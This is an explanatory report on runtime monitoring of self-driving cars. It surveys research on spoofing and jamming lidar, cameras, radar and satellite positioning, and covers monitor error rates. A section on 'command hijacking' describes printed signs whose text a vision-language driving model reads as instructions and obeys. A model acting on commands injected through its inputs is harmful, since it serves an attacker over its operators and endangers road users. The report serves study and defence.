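# Runtime verification of deployed AI against interference, with self-driving cars as the main example

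## What does it mean to verify an AI system while it runs?

Runtime verification means checking a system's behaviour against stated properties while the system operates. The name dates from a 2001 workshop on problems between software testing and mathematical proof, and some of the early work, at NASA's Ames Research Center, was on spacecraft and rovers. The idea is older than the name, since a watchdog timer, which restarts a stalled computer, is also a runtime check. Runtime verification has a new use in self-driving cars because their software acts on whatever data the sensors deliver, and a person at the roadside can change that data without touching the car.

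In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) interfered with the lidar of a research vehicle driving at night on a private road. The vehicle ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, and used lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, to detect obstacles. The team sent false laser returns into the sensor from the roadside. The vehicle, travelling at 15 km/h, stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the interference lasted.

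This was a development platform with an older kind of lidar. Many newer ones vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats this particular method. The car had not gone through the approval process of a commercial robotaxi. But even if it had passed every test in that process, and the results were all correct, it would still brake when nothing was there if none of the tests had included that false return.

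### From the sensor to the brakes

A sensor responds to light, sound or motion with a weak electrical signal, which its circuits amplify, filter and digitise. Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a light pulse. If the echo returns after a delay Δt, the distance to the object is d = cΔt/2, where c is the speed of light, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds puts an object 30 metres away. The formula assumes that the light came from the lidar and travelled straight out and straight back. Sato and colleagues violated the first assumption with light from another source, and Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, violated the second by using mirrors to redirect a car's own pulses.

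The other common sensors measure different things:

- A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction, with no direct measure of distance.
- Radar uses radio echoes to measure distance, and the shift in their frequency gives the relative speed of the object.
- An ultrasonic sensor times an echo of sound over the few metres that matter in parking.
- A GNSS receiver works out the car's position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites (GNSS is satellite positioning, of which GPS is one system).
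- An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rate of turn. Software can add these up to estimate how far the car has moved, though the error grows with time.

The car then uses the readings for perception and localisation. Perception software turns them into a list of objects, lanes and signs. Localisation estimates the car's position, usually by combining satellite position or camera images with a detailed map. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers, that self-driving cars need to know their position to within a lane, so they rely heavily on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate.

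*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes how lidar perception works in Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. The software uses a map to discard lidar points that lie off the road, then sorts the rest into a grid. A neural network gives each cell a probability of belonging to an obstacle. The software joins cells above a threshold into candidate objects and draws a box around each one. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next to estimate each object's speed and direction.

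From there, a prediction module estimates where each tracked object will go, a planning module chooses a path and a speed, and a control module turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each stage takes the previous stage's output as its description of the world. A false return that survives perception therefore reaches the planner as an ordinary obstacle, and it may seem more dangerous by then. Zhang and colleagues consider a phantom car at medium range. If the phantom persists over many frames and appears to move, the prediction module can extend its path until it crosses the victim's own, and the planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision. Fusion or tracking can also filter out a false reading, so an attack that fools a sensor may not change how the car drives.

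These failures can happen with or without a neural network. In the ghost-wall test, Autoware found obstacles by grouping neighbouring lidar points, a method that involves no training. Yahia and colleagues used a neural detector, which labelled their phantom a vehicle with up to 74% confidence. Both kinds of software failed because the points they received were consistent with a solid object.

Some newer driving systems replace several of these stages with a single network that turns sensor data into a driving path. Zhang and colleagues leave out of their survey such designs, which presumably offer fewer intermediate results to check.

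### Traces, monitors and verdicts

Engineers verify a system before release mainly through testing and formal proof. In testing, they choose inputs, run the system and compare its behaviour with what they wanted. A formal proof establishes mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. Proving a property over such a set is difficult for driving software because, as *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) notes, proof methods for neural networks only work on networks of modest size, and realistic sensors are hard to model.

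Runtime verification checks the current execution of the actual system on actual data, without making a claim about every possible input. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) divide the machinery into two parts. Instrumentation extracts observations from the running system, which form a trace when ordered by time. A monitor compares those observations with a property and returns a verdict, which can raise an alert or start a fallback. The verdict can be that the property holds, that it has failed, or that the trace so far is inconclusive.

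A monitor can detect violations of some properties but can never prove that they hold. For example, one entry on red violates the property "The car never enters a junction on red", but no finite number of drives without a violation proves it. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, a primer on the field by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, discusses at length which properties a monitor can decide.

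A small invented trace of a ghost wall illustrates the terms. The trace has five samples a second and comes from a car with both a lidar and a camera.

| Time (s) | Speed (km/h) | Nearest object by lidar | Nearest object by camera | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 15 | none | none | off |
| 0.2 | 15 | 12.0 m | none | off |
| 0.4 | 15 | 11.2 m | none | on |
| 0.6 | 13 | 10.4 m | none | on |
| 0.8 | 11 | 9.7 m | none | on |

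Suppose the engineers wrote a braking rule that requires the car to brake within half a second when the lidar reports an object within 15 metres. The object appears at 0.2 seconds and the brake comes on at 0.4, so the verdict is that the rule holds. Suppose they also wrote an agreement rule that requires any object the lidar reports within 15 metres to appear in the camera's list within half a second. The camera has not listed the object by the deadline at 0.7 seconds, so the next sample produces a verdict of failure.

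The braking rule is a sensible safety property, but it is useless against this attack because it relates the car's behaviour to the car's own picture of the world, which the attacker has changed. In road tests by Yahia and colleagues, a car driving at 8 km/h stopped for a phantom in every successful attack, and they observed that Autoware "performed exactly as it was designed to". To catch deception, a monitor needs properties that relate a sensor reading to something outside that sensor, such as a second sensor, a map or the laws of motion.

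Even then the check is indirect, because a system on the road, unlike one in a laboratory test, has no labelled right answer to be checked against. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues therefore have monitors measure surrogates, quantities that tend to go wrong when the system does. Agreement between lidar and camera is an imperfect surrogate for the wall being real. At night a camera can miss a real, unlit wall, and the agreement rule would then fail even though the lidar was right.

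The trace also shows why detecting a violation is different from preventing one. By the time the agreement rule fails, the car has been braking for 0.4 seconds. To prevent the violation, the monitor would have to reach its verdict before the planner used the object, or some other component would have to limit how hard the car may brake based on a single sensor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes monitors that watch a learned component's inputs and internal behaviour as well as its outputs. The earlier in that chain a problem is detected, the more time there is to act on it.

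A further job is recovery, which means returning the system to an acceptable state after something has gone wrong. When an automated vehicle cannot continue safely, its last resort is usually to reach a stable stopped state, called the minimal risk condition. This is a poor response to a ghost wall, because the attacker wanted the car to stop. Recovery in that case has to include establishing that the road is clear and driving on.

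### Faults and attacks

Engineers have long experience with sensors that fail by chance. They can estimate the rate of random faults from enough hours of driving, and redundancy works well against them. If a lidar and a camera each independently report a false obstacle in one frame out of 10,000, both will report one in the same frame about once in 100 million frames.

That arithmetic does not apply to an attack, because someone who can deceive both sensors will deceive them together, at a moment of their choosing, perhaps when a lorry is close behind. Unlike a fault, an attacker can also search for the inputs on which the software is weakest. When Cao and colleagues first injected false lidar points in shapes taken from earlier work, Apollo's perception software reported no obstacle. They then searched for arrangements of points that the neural network would detect as an obstacle, and the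 success rate rose to around 75% on average. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the software, and demonstrated the resulting emergency braking only in simulation.

An attack and a benign fault can look the same from inside the car. Zhang and colleagues grade sensor errors by intensity, and their lowest grade covers errors that are either invisible or indistinguishable from benign faults. A monitor may therefore report correctly that a sensor is wrong without any evidence of the cause. The cause may not matter much for the next second of driving, but it matters a great deal for estimating how often the monitor will fail, because attackers don't act at a fixed rate.

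An attacker can interfere with a car in several ways. In a software intrusion, the attacker gets into the vehicle's computers or networks and alters code or data. In physical tampering, the attacker handles the vehicle, for instance by opening a sensor housing or cutting a cable. In a contactless attack, the attacker interferes with a sensor from a distance, without touching the vehicle or entering its software. Placing a misleading sign or a mirror beside the road counts as contactless, since the attacker touches only the surroundings. The discussion from here on is about contactless attacks.

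Contactless attacks get past the defences that work against the other two kinds of attack. Encryption and access control protect data once it is digital, and locks and seals protect hardware. A false laser pulse enters through the same opening as a real one and, as Cao and colleagues point out, doesn't alter how the digital measurement is processed or transmitted. Ordinary quality control is not much help either, because sensor tests concentrate on accuracy under the signals the sensor is meant to receive and largely overlook its response to others, as Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find in *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*.

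Interference can jam a sensor, overwhelming it so that it cannot measure, or spoof it, feeding it a false signal that it registers as real. Jamming deprives the car of a source of information, often in a way that software can detect, while spoofing leaves a full stream of plausible data, some of which is false.

### Counting a monitor's errors

Every monitor makes mistakes, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many are missed interference and how many are false alarms. Suppose engineers test a monitor on 10,000 one-second stretches of driving, 100 of which contain interference. The counts below are invented.

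| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No interference | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The true positive rate is the share of stretches with interference that set off an alarm, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of clean stretches that set off an alarm, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. A miss leaves the car acting on false data, while a false alarm makes it slow, stop or ignore a sensor for no reason. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) counts such interventions as a loss of availability, to be weighed against the gain in safety. Engineers can usually make a monitor more sensitive, but this tends to raise both rates.

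A monitor with a 1% false positive rate that gives one verdict per second will raise about 36 false alarms in every hour of clean driving. In the invented trial, roughly half of the 194 alarms were genuine, but only because the engineers had put interference into one stretch in every hundred. Interference is presumably far rarer on ordinary roads, so almost every alarm there would be false.

The 95% true positive rate holds only for the attacks that the engineers thought to include, and in the proportions they chose. An adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and designs attacks to pass it, will study the five that got through and use more like them.

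## How can a self-driving car be interfered with from a distance?

Like lidar, a car's other sensors depend on assumptions about where their signals come from. A satellite receiver, for example, works as long as its signals come from satellites. Researchers have interfered with every common car sensor by breaking such assumptions. Much of the evidence comes from laboratories, recorded data or slow vehicles, so the conditions of each test matter as much as its success rate.

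### The first experiments on car sensors

Early research on car security mostly concerned the computers and networks inside the vehicle. In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues (2015) studied attacks on the sensors. They tested one driver-assistance camera and one lidar in a laboratory, with cheap equipment and no inside knowledge of either device.

A camera adjusts its exposure to the brightness of the scene, but only within limits. In one experiment, researchers shone light into the lens from up to two metres away, and the strongest sources overexposed the image until the pattern behind them disappeared. One source, invisible to people, blinded the camera for the five seconds it was on, and the picture returned 0.3 seconds after the light went off. The camera never adjusted to a laser.

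The lidar could not tell its own echoes from copies of them. Petit and colleagues picked up its pulses and sent back delayed copies, which made a real wall one metre away also appear at about 40, 50 and 70 metres. The lidar's tracking software labelled the false walls as large unknown objects and occasionally as cars. It soon lost track of them, though, and counted one false wall as three new objects within half a second. Delays in the equipment also prevented false objects from appearing nearer than 20 metres. Petit and colleagues argued that a false wall 40 metres ahead would still matter at high speed, when a car covers that distance in about a second, but they did not test this on a vehicle.

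Yan, Xu and Liu (2016) then studied production cars in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested ultrasonic sensors, radar and cameras, which were already common in cars, and did most of their vehicle tests on a Tesla Model S.

An ultrasonic parking sensor treats the first echo above a loudness threshold as the nearest obstacle. In laboratory tests on eight models, jamming the sensors with continuous ultrasound caused opposite errors depending on the design. Some sensors mistook the noise for an echo and reported an obstacle almost touching them. Others treated it as background noise and raised their threshold above the level of the real echo, so they reported no obstacle.

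The cars, which included models from Audi, Volkswagen, Tesla and Ford, made the more dangerous error of losing an obstacle they had detected before the jamming started, without sounding an alarm. When a person was driving the Tesla with parking assistance, the jamming worked from up to 10 metres away. When the Tesla was parking itself, or moving in its "summon" mode with the driver outside, the jammer had to be within about a metre, and the car ignored obstacles and hit them.

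This kind of jamming is hard to notice because the sensor gives the same reading as it would in an empty parking space. Spoofing, which requires a false pulse to arrive before the real echo, was less reliable. The team could make the car display an obstacle in an empty space, but the readings usually just jumped around.

Yan and colleagues blinded cameras on a laboratory bench but did not spoof them. They thought spoofing a camera by interfering with the sensor itself would be extremely difficult. A bright lamp whited out the image, and a laser blinded the camera for about three seconds. At close range, the laser permanently damaged it. Infrared light had blinded the camera that Petit and colleagues tested, but it had no effect in this study, which Yan's team attributed to a good filter.

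### Making lidar report objects that are not there

The false walls that Petit and colleagues created were too far away to make a slow car brake. Older lidars fire in a fixed sequence, and later researchers found that an attacker can therefore anticipate the next pulse and place false points much closer to the car, even closer than the attacker is. Cao and colleagues reproduced this method on one widely used lidar before attacking Apollo.

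The researchers' laser affected a strip only eight degrees wide. They suspected this was too narrow to imitate an obstacle just in front of the car, which may be why Apollo ignored the first shapes they tried. In the search that followed, a standard optimisation method succeeded only 30% of the time because it kept getting stuck on arrangements that no small change could improve. Starting the search from many different positions raised the average success rate to 75%.

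The study simulated an attack that caused emergency braking and another on a car waiting at a red light. In the second, a phantom obstacle in front of the car kept it there after the light changed. This would not cause a collision, but it could block a junction for as long as the attacker wished.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) explained why so few points were enough to fake a car in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. A real car a few metres ahead returns about 2,000 lidar points, yet Apollo had accepted a phantom made of 60. Detectors have to recognise cars that are partly hidden, and if a van blocks most of a car from view, the lidar may receive only a few dozen points from it. A car directly in front with nothing in the way cannot return so few points, but the detectors had not learned that something must be hiding the rest of a car that sparse.

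Sun and colleagues used this to attack detectors without knowing how they worked internally. They took the sparse patterns that partly hidden cars produce and placed them in the open space in front of the victim. This fooled three different designs of detector about 80% of the time on average. The earlier method depended much more on the particular software. None of the 20 patterns that the team had optimised to fool Apollo worked on either of the other two detectors.

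The team got the 80% figure by adding points in software to about 15,000 recorded scenes. They established how many points an attacker could add, and where, through laser experiments on only one model of lidar.

### Making real objects disappear

A phantom object usually makes a car stop, while hiding a real object can make it fail to stop. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes an attack called PLA-LiDAR that could create phantoms and hide real objects by adding false points with a chosen shape and position. This required the attacker to stay synchronized with the scan of a rotating lidar.

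Many newer lidars make this difficult by varying the timing of their pulses or by giving each pulse a recognisable pattern, or fingerprint. Manufacturers introduced these features to stop lidars on different cars from interfering with each other, as *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) notes, but the features also hinder attackers.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) measured how much difference this makes in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, testing nine commercial lidars from both generations and three major types of object detector trained on five datasets. Earlier studies had considered only one lidar, an older model. Their assumptions about what an attacker could do held for that model but not for the other eight. The ghost cars of 2019 and 2020 are therefore good evidence of how detectors fail, but not of what an attacker could do to a newer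 lidar.

The same team also found a way to remove objects without synchronizing the attack with the lidar. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* explains that the attacker floods the receiver with far more pulses than the lidar sends out. Some false light arrives whenever the receiver is detecting light, so varying the timing of the lidar's pulses doesn't help. Almost every measurement then gives a random distance, and the shape of the real object is lost in the noise.

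This attack is closer to jamming than to spoofing, as this report uses those terms. It takes less precision than spoofing because the attacker only has to disrupt a car's shape in the sensor data, not create a fake one. It also leaves more evidence, because a large region of random points looks nothing like an ordinary road, even though each point could pass for a real one.

The study combined real-world tests with computer modelling to reach its 15 new findings, according to Newswise's announcement of the results, *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*. *WIP* (2024), a work-in-progress paper on attacks at cruising speed, describes aiming a laser at the lidar of a fast-moving car as a significant technical challenge.

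### Radio interference with a lidar's electronics

Any wire can act as an antenna, so a strong enough radio signal can create a voltage inside a lidar. The lidar's circuits can then process this voltage as if it were a measurement from the light detector, even though no false light has entered the sensor.

In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), Jin, Jiang and colleagues tested the effects of radio interference on five commercial lidars, three that rotate and two that steer their beams with tiny mirrors. Lidars have shielding, and manufacturers test their resistance to radio interference before sale, but the team still produced four different effects.

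| Effect | What happened to the lidar | Result in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Distance error | Points moved slightly nearer or farther | Errors of about 10 cm, which had little effect on five object detectors |
| Removal | Points moved far from their true position or vanished | A car hidden from a detector, with the source up to 5.5 m away |
| Injection | False points appeared, in one case in the shape of a pedestrian | More than 16,000 points on one lidar, against at most 3,000 in earlier laser attacks |
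| Shutdown | The lidar switched itself off until someone restarted it | Two models, from 30 cm and 50 cm |

The shutdown is of particular interest because it exploits a runtime check meant to protect the lidar. A lidar monitors its own temperature, power supply and motor. If something is wrong, it may mark its data as invalid or switch off, partly because a laser that stops moving could injure someone's eyes. Jin and colleagues interfered with the monitoring components, so the lidar detected a fault that did not exist and responded as designed. They suggest that an attacker could do this to a car waiting at a red light, and the lidar would still be off when the car drove away.

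Removal was also tested on a moving vehicle at less than 10 km/h. In one set of tests, the attacker's car drove close to the victim along a straight road and was hidden from the detector in 436 of 500 lidar frames (87.2%). In the other, the attacker waited at the roadside while the victim turned, and the car was hidden in 167 of 200 frames (83.5%).

Those frames came from five runs of each kind, so the hundreds of frames are not independent trials. The detector also used lidar alone, and a system with cameras might still have detected the car. The attacker had to be within about four metres, whereas laser attacks have worked from more than 30. However, the radio source needed only rough aiming, while aiming precisely is one of the main difficulties with a laser. Jin and colleagues did not test a commercial autonomous vehicle and expected that its additional sensors and safety measures could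 change the outcome.

### Changing the distance that cameras estimate

Two cameras side by side can measure distance. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts. If the shift is *d* pixels, the distance is

Z = fB / d,

where *f* is the focal length of the cameras in pixels and *B* is the gap between them. To find *d*, stereo software takes a small patch of one image and looks for the same patch in the other. This relies on there being only one good match.

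*DoubleStar* (2021) used two projected lights to fool software that judges distance with two cameras. The software mistook two separate bright spots for one object seen by both cameras, calculated the shift between them, and reported a nearby obstacle where there was only glare. The attacker could change the obstacle's apparent distance by moving the lights.

A repeating pattern on a real object creates the same ambiguity. Suppose, for illustration, that *fB* is 100, so the back of a car 10 metres away appears with a shift of 10 pixels. If the car carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 5 and 15 pixels will match equally well, giving distances of 20 metres and 6.7 metres. An object can therefore appear too close or too far away, and the error tends to be larger when it appears too far away.

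It is less clear how easily this works in practice. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that simply repeating a pattern inside a patch had almost no effect. The depth model estimated that a patch 7 metres away was at 7.1 metres. It may have used the edges of the patch or its surroundings to find the right match. *DepthVanish* therefore optimises the structure of the pattern, including the gaps within it.

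In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), however, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues found that simple repeating patterns gave an attacker fine control over the estimated depth, without machine learning. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras divide the scene into pixels and to the calibration that lines up the two images. If that is right, some simple patterns should work much better than others, which might explain the earlier failure.

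Researchers tested the attack on two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial stereo cameras. On one of those cameras, the attack made an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real-world driving test, half a second of interference triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving system. The researchers showed that the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h, but only in the CARLA driving simulator.

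University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes physical tests in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the car behind judged part of it to be closer than it was. They used a real vehicle at a controlled test facility. The driving result they describe is unnecessary braking. The opposite error, making an obstacle seem farther away, could be worse because the car might brake too late.

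Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, pointed out that a fence or any other regularly spaced object can cause the same error without an attacker. An engineer who finds a false depth reading in a car's records would therefore need other evidence to show that someone caused it on purpose.

### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras

Light can also corrupt a camera's image in ways other than dazzling it. Many cameras read out the image one row at a time, and researchers have exploited this by using rapidly changing light to add stripes across the image, hide objects or make a traffic light appear a different colour. A more recent attack exploits how cameras handle scenes that are partly bright and partly dark.

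No single exposure captures both a dark road and bright headlights well. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). Merging works if the lighting stays the same throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used pulsed light to violate that assumption. Some exposures catch more of the pulses than others, so the merged image can be too bright, too dark or missing detail. The attacker doesn't need to know how the camera merges its exposures or to synchronise exactly with it.

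The researchers tested eight cameras, including a phone, home security cameras and a driver-assistance camera. To check that the pattern of pulses mattered and not just the extra light, they also used a steady light and one that flashed at random frequencies. On a Wyze security camera, both comparison lights made the picture much brighter, while the attack made it slightly darker than with no added light. The camera turned on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as it would at night, in all ten trials of the attack and in none of the 20 comparison trials.

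The other cameras reacted differently. About half of an iPhone's frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, and about a quarter were at least 80% darker than under random flashing. Several cameras mainly produced brighter frames. A camera that wasn't using HDR also lost at least half its brightness in 27% to 30% of frames, so merging exposures cannot explain all of the disturbance.

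The driving test used openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a parked car with the light three metres in front of the camera. Openpilot normally displayed a green path on a clear road and a red path when there was an object ahead. During the attack, it displayed neither. Domeke and colleagues could not observe the software's internal state and do not claim to know which part failed.

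In the recorded images, a traffic cone became much harder to see, losing at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, but glare and a dark band across the picture damaged those images.

On the iPhone, the effect at eight metres was about a fifth as strong as at two metres, and moderate surrounding light almost eliminated it. The attack is therefore mainly a concern at night and at short range. The car was parked, so the test could not show whether openpilot would have braked, steered or handed control back to the driver.

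### Radar and the car's position

Car radar typically sends out a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies shows how long the echo took. The calculation works only if signals of the right frequency and shape are echoes of the radar's own wave.

Yan and colleagues tested radar jamming on a stationary Tesla. A cart of equipment stood two to three metres in front of the car, and the car's display showed it as a vehicle. When they jammed the radar, the vehicle disappeared from the display at once, and it returned when they stopped. They repeated this many times, with Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system on and off, and got the same result every time.

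Their spoofing was much less controlled. They made the displayed distance change back and forth, but they came across this effect while adjusting their jamming signal. They did not show that they could make a false object appear where they wanted. These results are also ten years old and cover only one radar model.

Satellite positioning (GNSS) depends on signals that are very weak when they reach the ground. Most civilian signals follow a public format and carry no proof of their origin, so a receiver may lock on to stronger imitations. It will then get the wrong position from a correct calculation, because the arrival times it uses are false. Petit and colleagues left GNSS out of their experiments partly because transmitting on those frequencies requires a licence, and partly because other researchers had already demonstrated attacks on it.

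If a false satellite position suddenly jumped 50 metres, it would conflict with the car's wheel and inertial sensors, which would register no such movement. A gradual drift is harder to notice. Suppose the false position moves left by 10 centimetres every second. Each change is small enough to look like ordinary satellite error, but after 20 seconds the total is two metres. If the positioning software accepts the drift, the car will steer right to compensate and leave its lane, while its recorded position stays in the centre.

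Whether interfering with satellite positioning works depends on how much weight the car gives it compared with its cameras, lidar and map. Position estimates from those sources can drift too. A car can estimate its movement by lining up each lidar scan with earlier ones, assuming that most of the surroundings stay still. It takes the shift that gives the best fit as its own movement. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used lidar spoofing to add false points that change from one scan to the next, which disturbs the fit and makes the estimated position drift.

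Earlier attacks of this type often failed in cities and inside buildings, presumably because the many real walls and corners outweighed the false points. Nagata and colleagues designed the shape and movement of their false points around how the software matches scans, and report much higher success there. A map-matching lidar is therefore not always an independent check on GNSS.

Inertial sensors can also be interfered with, even though they receive no signal from outside the car. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which loud sound crashed a drone by causing false readings from its gyroscope, which measures rotation.

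### Printed text that becomes an instruction

All of these attacks corrupt a measurement, but *CHAI* (2026) studies "command hijacking", an attack that works on a car whose cameras work normally. It targets the vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Some experimental driving systems use such a model to describe the road and choose what to do next.

A vision-language model can read writing in images, including road signs, and it also receives its instructions as text. Developers assume that it will follow their text and treat the writing on a sign as part of the scene, but nothing in the model strictly separates the two. An attacker can therefore print a command on a sign and place it where the camera will see it. The model reads the command correctly and acts on it, whereas attacks on ordinary sign recognition make the software misread the sign.

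*CHAI* reports a success rate of 81.8% against DriveLM, a driving system based on a vision-language model, in simulated tests where the sign appeared in the images supplied to the model. The physical driving tests used a small robotic vehicle and real printed signs. They show that the command can still work after being printed and photographed by a moving camera, but a small robot doesn't have the other sensors and braking systems of a road car.

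A monitor can detect a ghost wall by comparing sensors, but that wouldn't expose this attack. The printed sign is really there, so a second camera or a lidar would only confirm it.

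## Do these attacks work on moving cars in traffic?

Researchers have stopped or crashed slow-moving vehicles by interfering with their sensors. They have also corrupted the lidar data of a car travelling at 60 km/h, but a person was driving it. Evidence of what would happen to a self-driving car at that speed comes mostly from simulation and inference.

An attack can succeed at three levels. It can cause a false sensor reading, make the perception system detect an object that isn't there or miss a real one, or make the car move dangerously. Published success rates often refer to one of the first two levels, and an attack that succeeds at one level can still fail at the next.

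### From a false reading to a dangerous movement

Zhang and colleagues traced how errors spread through the car's software in each of the attacks they surveyed. Two of the properties they graded, precision and continuity, explain many of the failures. Precision is how accurately an attacker can cause the error they want. Weather, lighting and sensor noise reduce it, and the attacker rarely knows exactly which sensors and software the car has. Continuity is how reliably the attacker can sustain the error from one frame to the next.

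Sustaining an attack over consecutive frames is harder than succeeding in a single frame. If frames were independent, an attack that worked in 90% of them would work for a full second of driving, at ten frames a second, only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

How continuously an attack must work depends on whether it is meant to hide a real car or create a phantom one. Tracking software keeps a car on its list through a few missed detections, so hiding the car means blocking detection for longer than that. The software can also keep a phantom on its list through a few frames in which the attack fails.

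Making a car perceive a false object may not change how it drives. The object usually has to appear close to the car's path to cause hard braking, but nearby objects produce dense, detailed sensor data that is difficult to fake. Other errors matter only in certain places. A missed stop sign is dangerous at a junction with crossing traffic, but it may not matter if the car's map already contains the sign.

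Researchers often test attacks on a few algorithms joined together, but a complete driving system can behave differently. One published attack placed objects around a parked car so that the software predicted the car would move. According to Zhang and colleagues, this would not work on Apollo, which doesn't predict paths for stationary objects. Apollo also smooths the paths of moving objects before prediction, which removes some of the small errors that other attacks rely on.

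Later stages can also make an error worse. In an experiment on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the prediction software to use, so the car had no predicted path.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether these attacks work against sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues analysed 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, and researchers had tested only four of them on a system that combined sensors. The other 55 might fail on such a system, because a car hidden from lidar may still be obvious to a camera. But attackers can also design an attack so that the false lidar data dominates the combined result.

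These feasibility findings are expert judgements. Two specialists separately drew a diagram of how each attack would spread through the car, then resolved the differences between their diagrams. Fifteen researchers reviewed diagrams of papers they had written or knew well. On every measure, at least 90% rated the diagrams correct or largely correct, but only 53% were satisfied with how the diagrams represented uncertainty.

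### Two ways to brake for a ghost vehicle

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a lidar attack that creates a phantom car to make the victim car brake hard. In the most direct version, the detector reports a car just ahead and the planner brakes for it. They consider this version often impractical because it is hard to place a convincing phantom within about five metres of a modern lidar.

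The other route, described earlier, is through trajectory prediction. A moving phantom at medium range makes the planner brake for a predicted collision. The attacker doesn't have to fake a car at close range, but must keep the phantom moving consistently over many frames. Zhang and colleagues consider this achievable with existing methods.

They reached that conclusion by analysis and did not demonstrate it on a car. Earlier work that they cite found it much harder to keep a prediction wrong for six frames than for one. The attacker must still place false points precisely, which is difficult at any range if the lidar varies its timing. Attacking prediction therefore seems to solve the problem of distance but not that of newer hardware.

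The attack that stopped a research vehicle with a ghost wall used the direct route, but its target was an older lidar. Whether either route is practical may depend mainly on the lidar.

### Lidar attacks at up to 60 km/h

That ghost wall came from one of several tests Sato and colleagues ran to see whether lidar attacks work at realistic speeds and distances. They report that earlier laser attacks on moving lidars had reached speeds of at most 5 km/h and distances of at most 15 metres. They built a roadside system that located the lidar on an approaching car, stayed aimed at it and sent false light signals into it from up to 110 metres away.

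In the high-speed tests, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a straight, flat private road. A pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane. The team tried to hide the pedestrian from the detection software at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs at each speed.

They tested two newer lidars, one of which used pulse fingerprinting to recognise its own light. Flooding the receiver with pulses, as in the team's earlier work, worked on the lidar without fingerprinting, but the other needed a new version of the attack that concentrated its pulses on the moments when the lidar was scanning the pedestrian. The table gives the results at 60 km/h and how often the software detected the pedestrian without an attack.

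| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: attack success | No fingerprinting: detected without attack | Fingerprinting: attack success | Fingerprinting: detected without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
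| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

With the lidar that lacks fingerprinting, the software normally detected the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres, but the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. Twenty metres is roughly the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. The attack was no less successful at higher speeds.

The result for the lidar with fingerprinting is harder to interpret. At 20 to 30 metres, the detection software missed the pedestrian about half the time, with or without an attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success at close range mainly to their system sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's light, which it needed for timing. But because the detection software performed so poorly, the figures for the last 50 metres are weak evidence of how well the attack would work against good software.

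The team also projected a ghost wall at the car while it drove at 60 km/h with an older lidar. They added about 1,000 false points on average when the wall was 20 to 30 metres away, and fewer at other distances. They argue that a self-driving car would have had to brake hard, but the test car had no driving software that could react.

The tests in which software drove the vehicle were much slower because the team wanted to avoid damaging the test site. In one, the research vehicle approached an inflatable model of an SUV at 5 km/h. Without interference, it stopped seven metres short. During the attack, it failed to detect the model and drove into it. This test and the ghost-wall test both used an older lidar, and the software detected obstacles with lidar alone.

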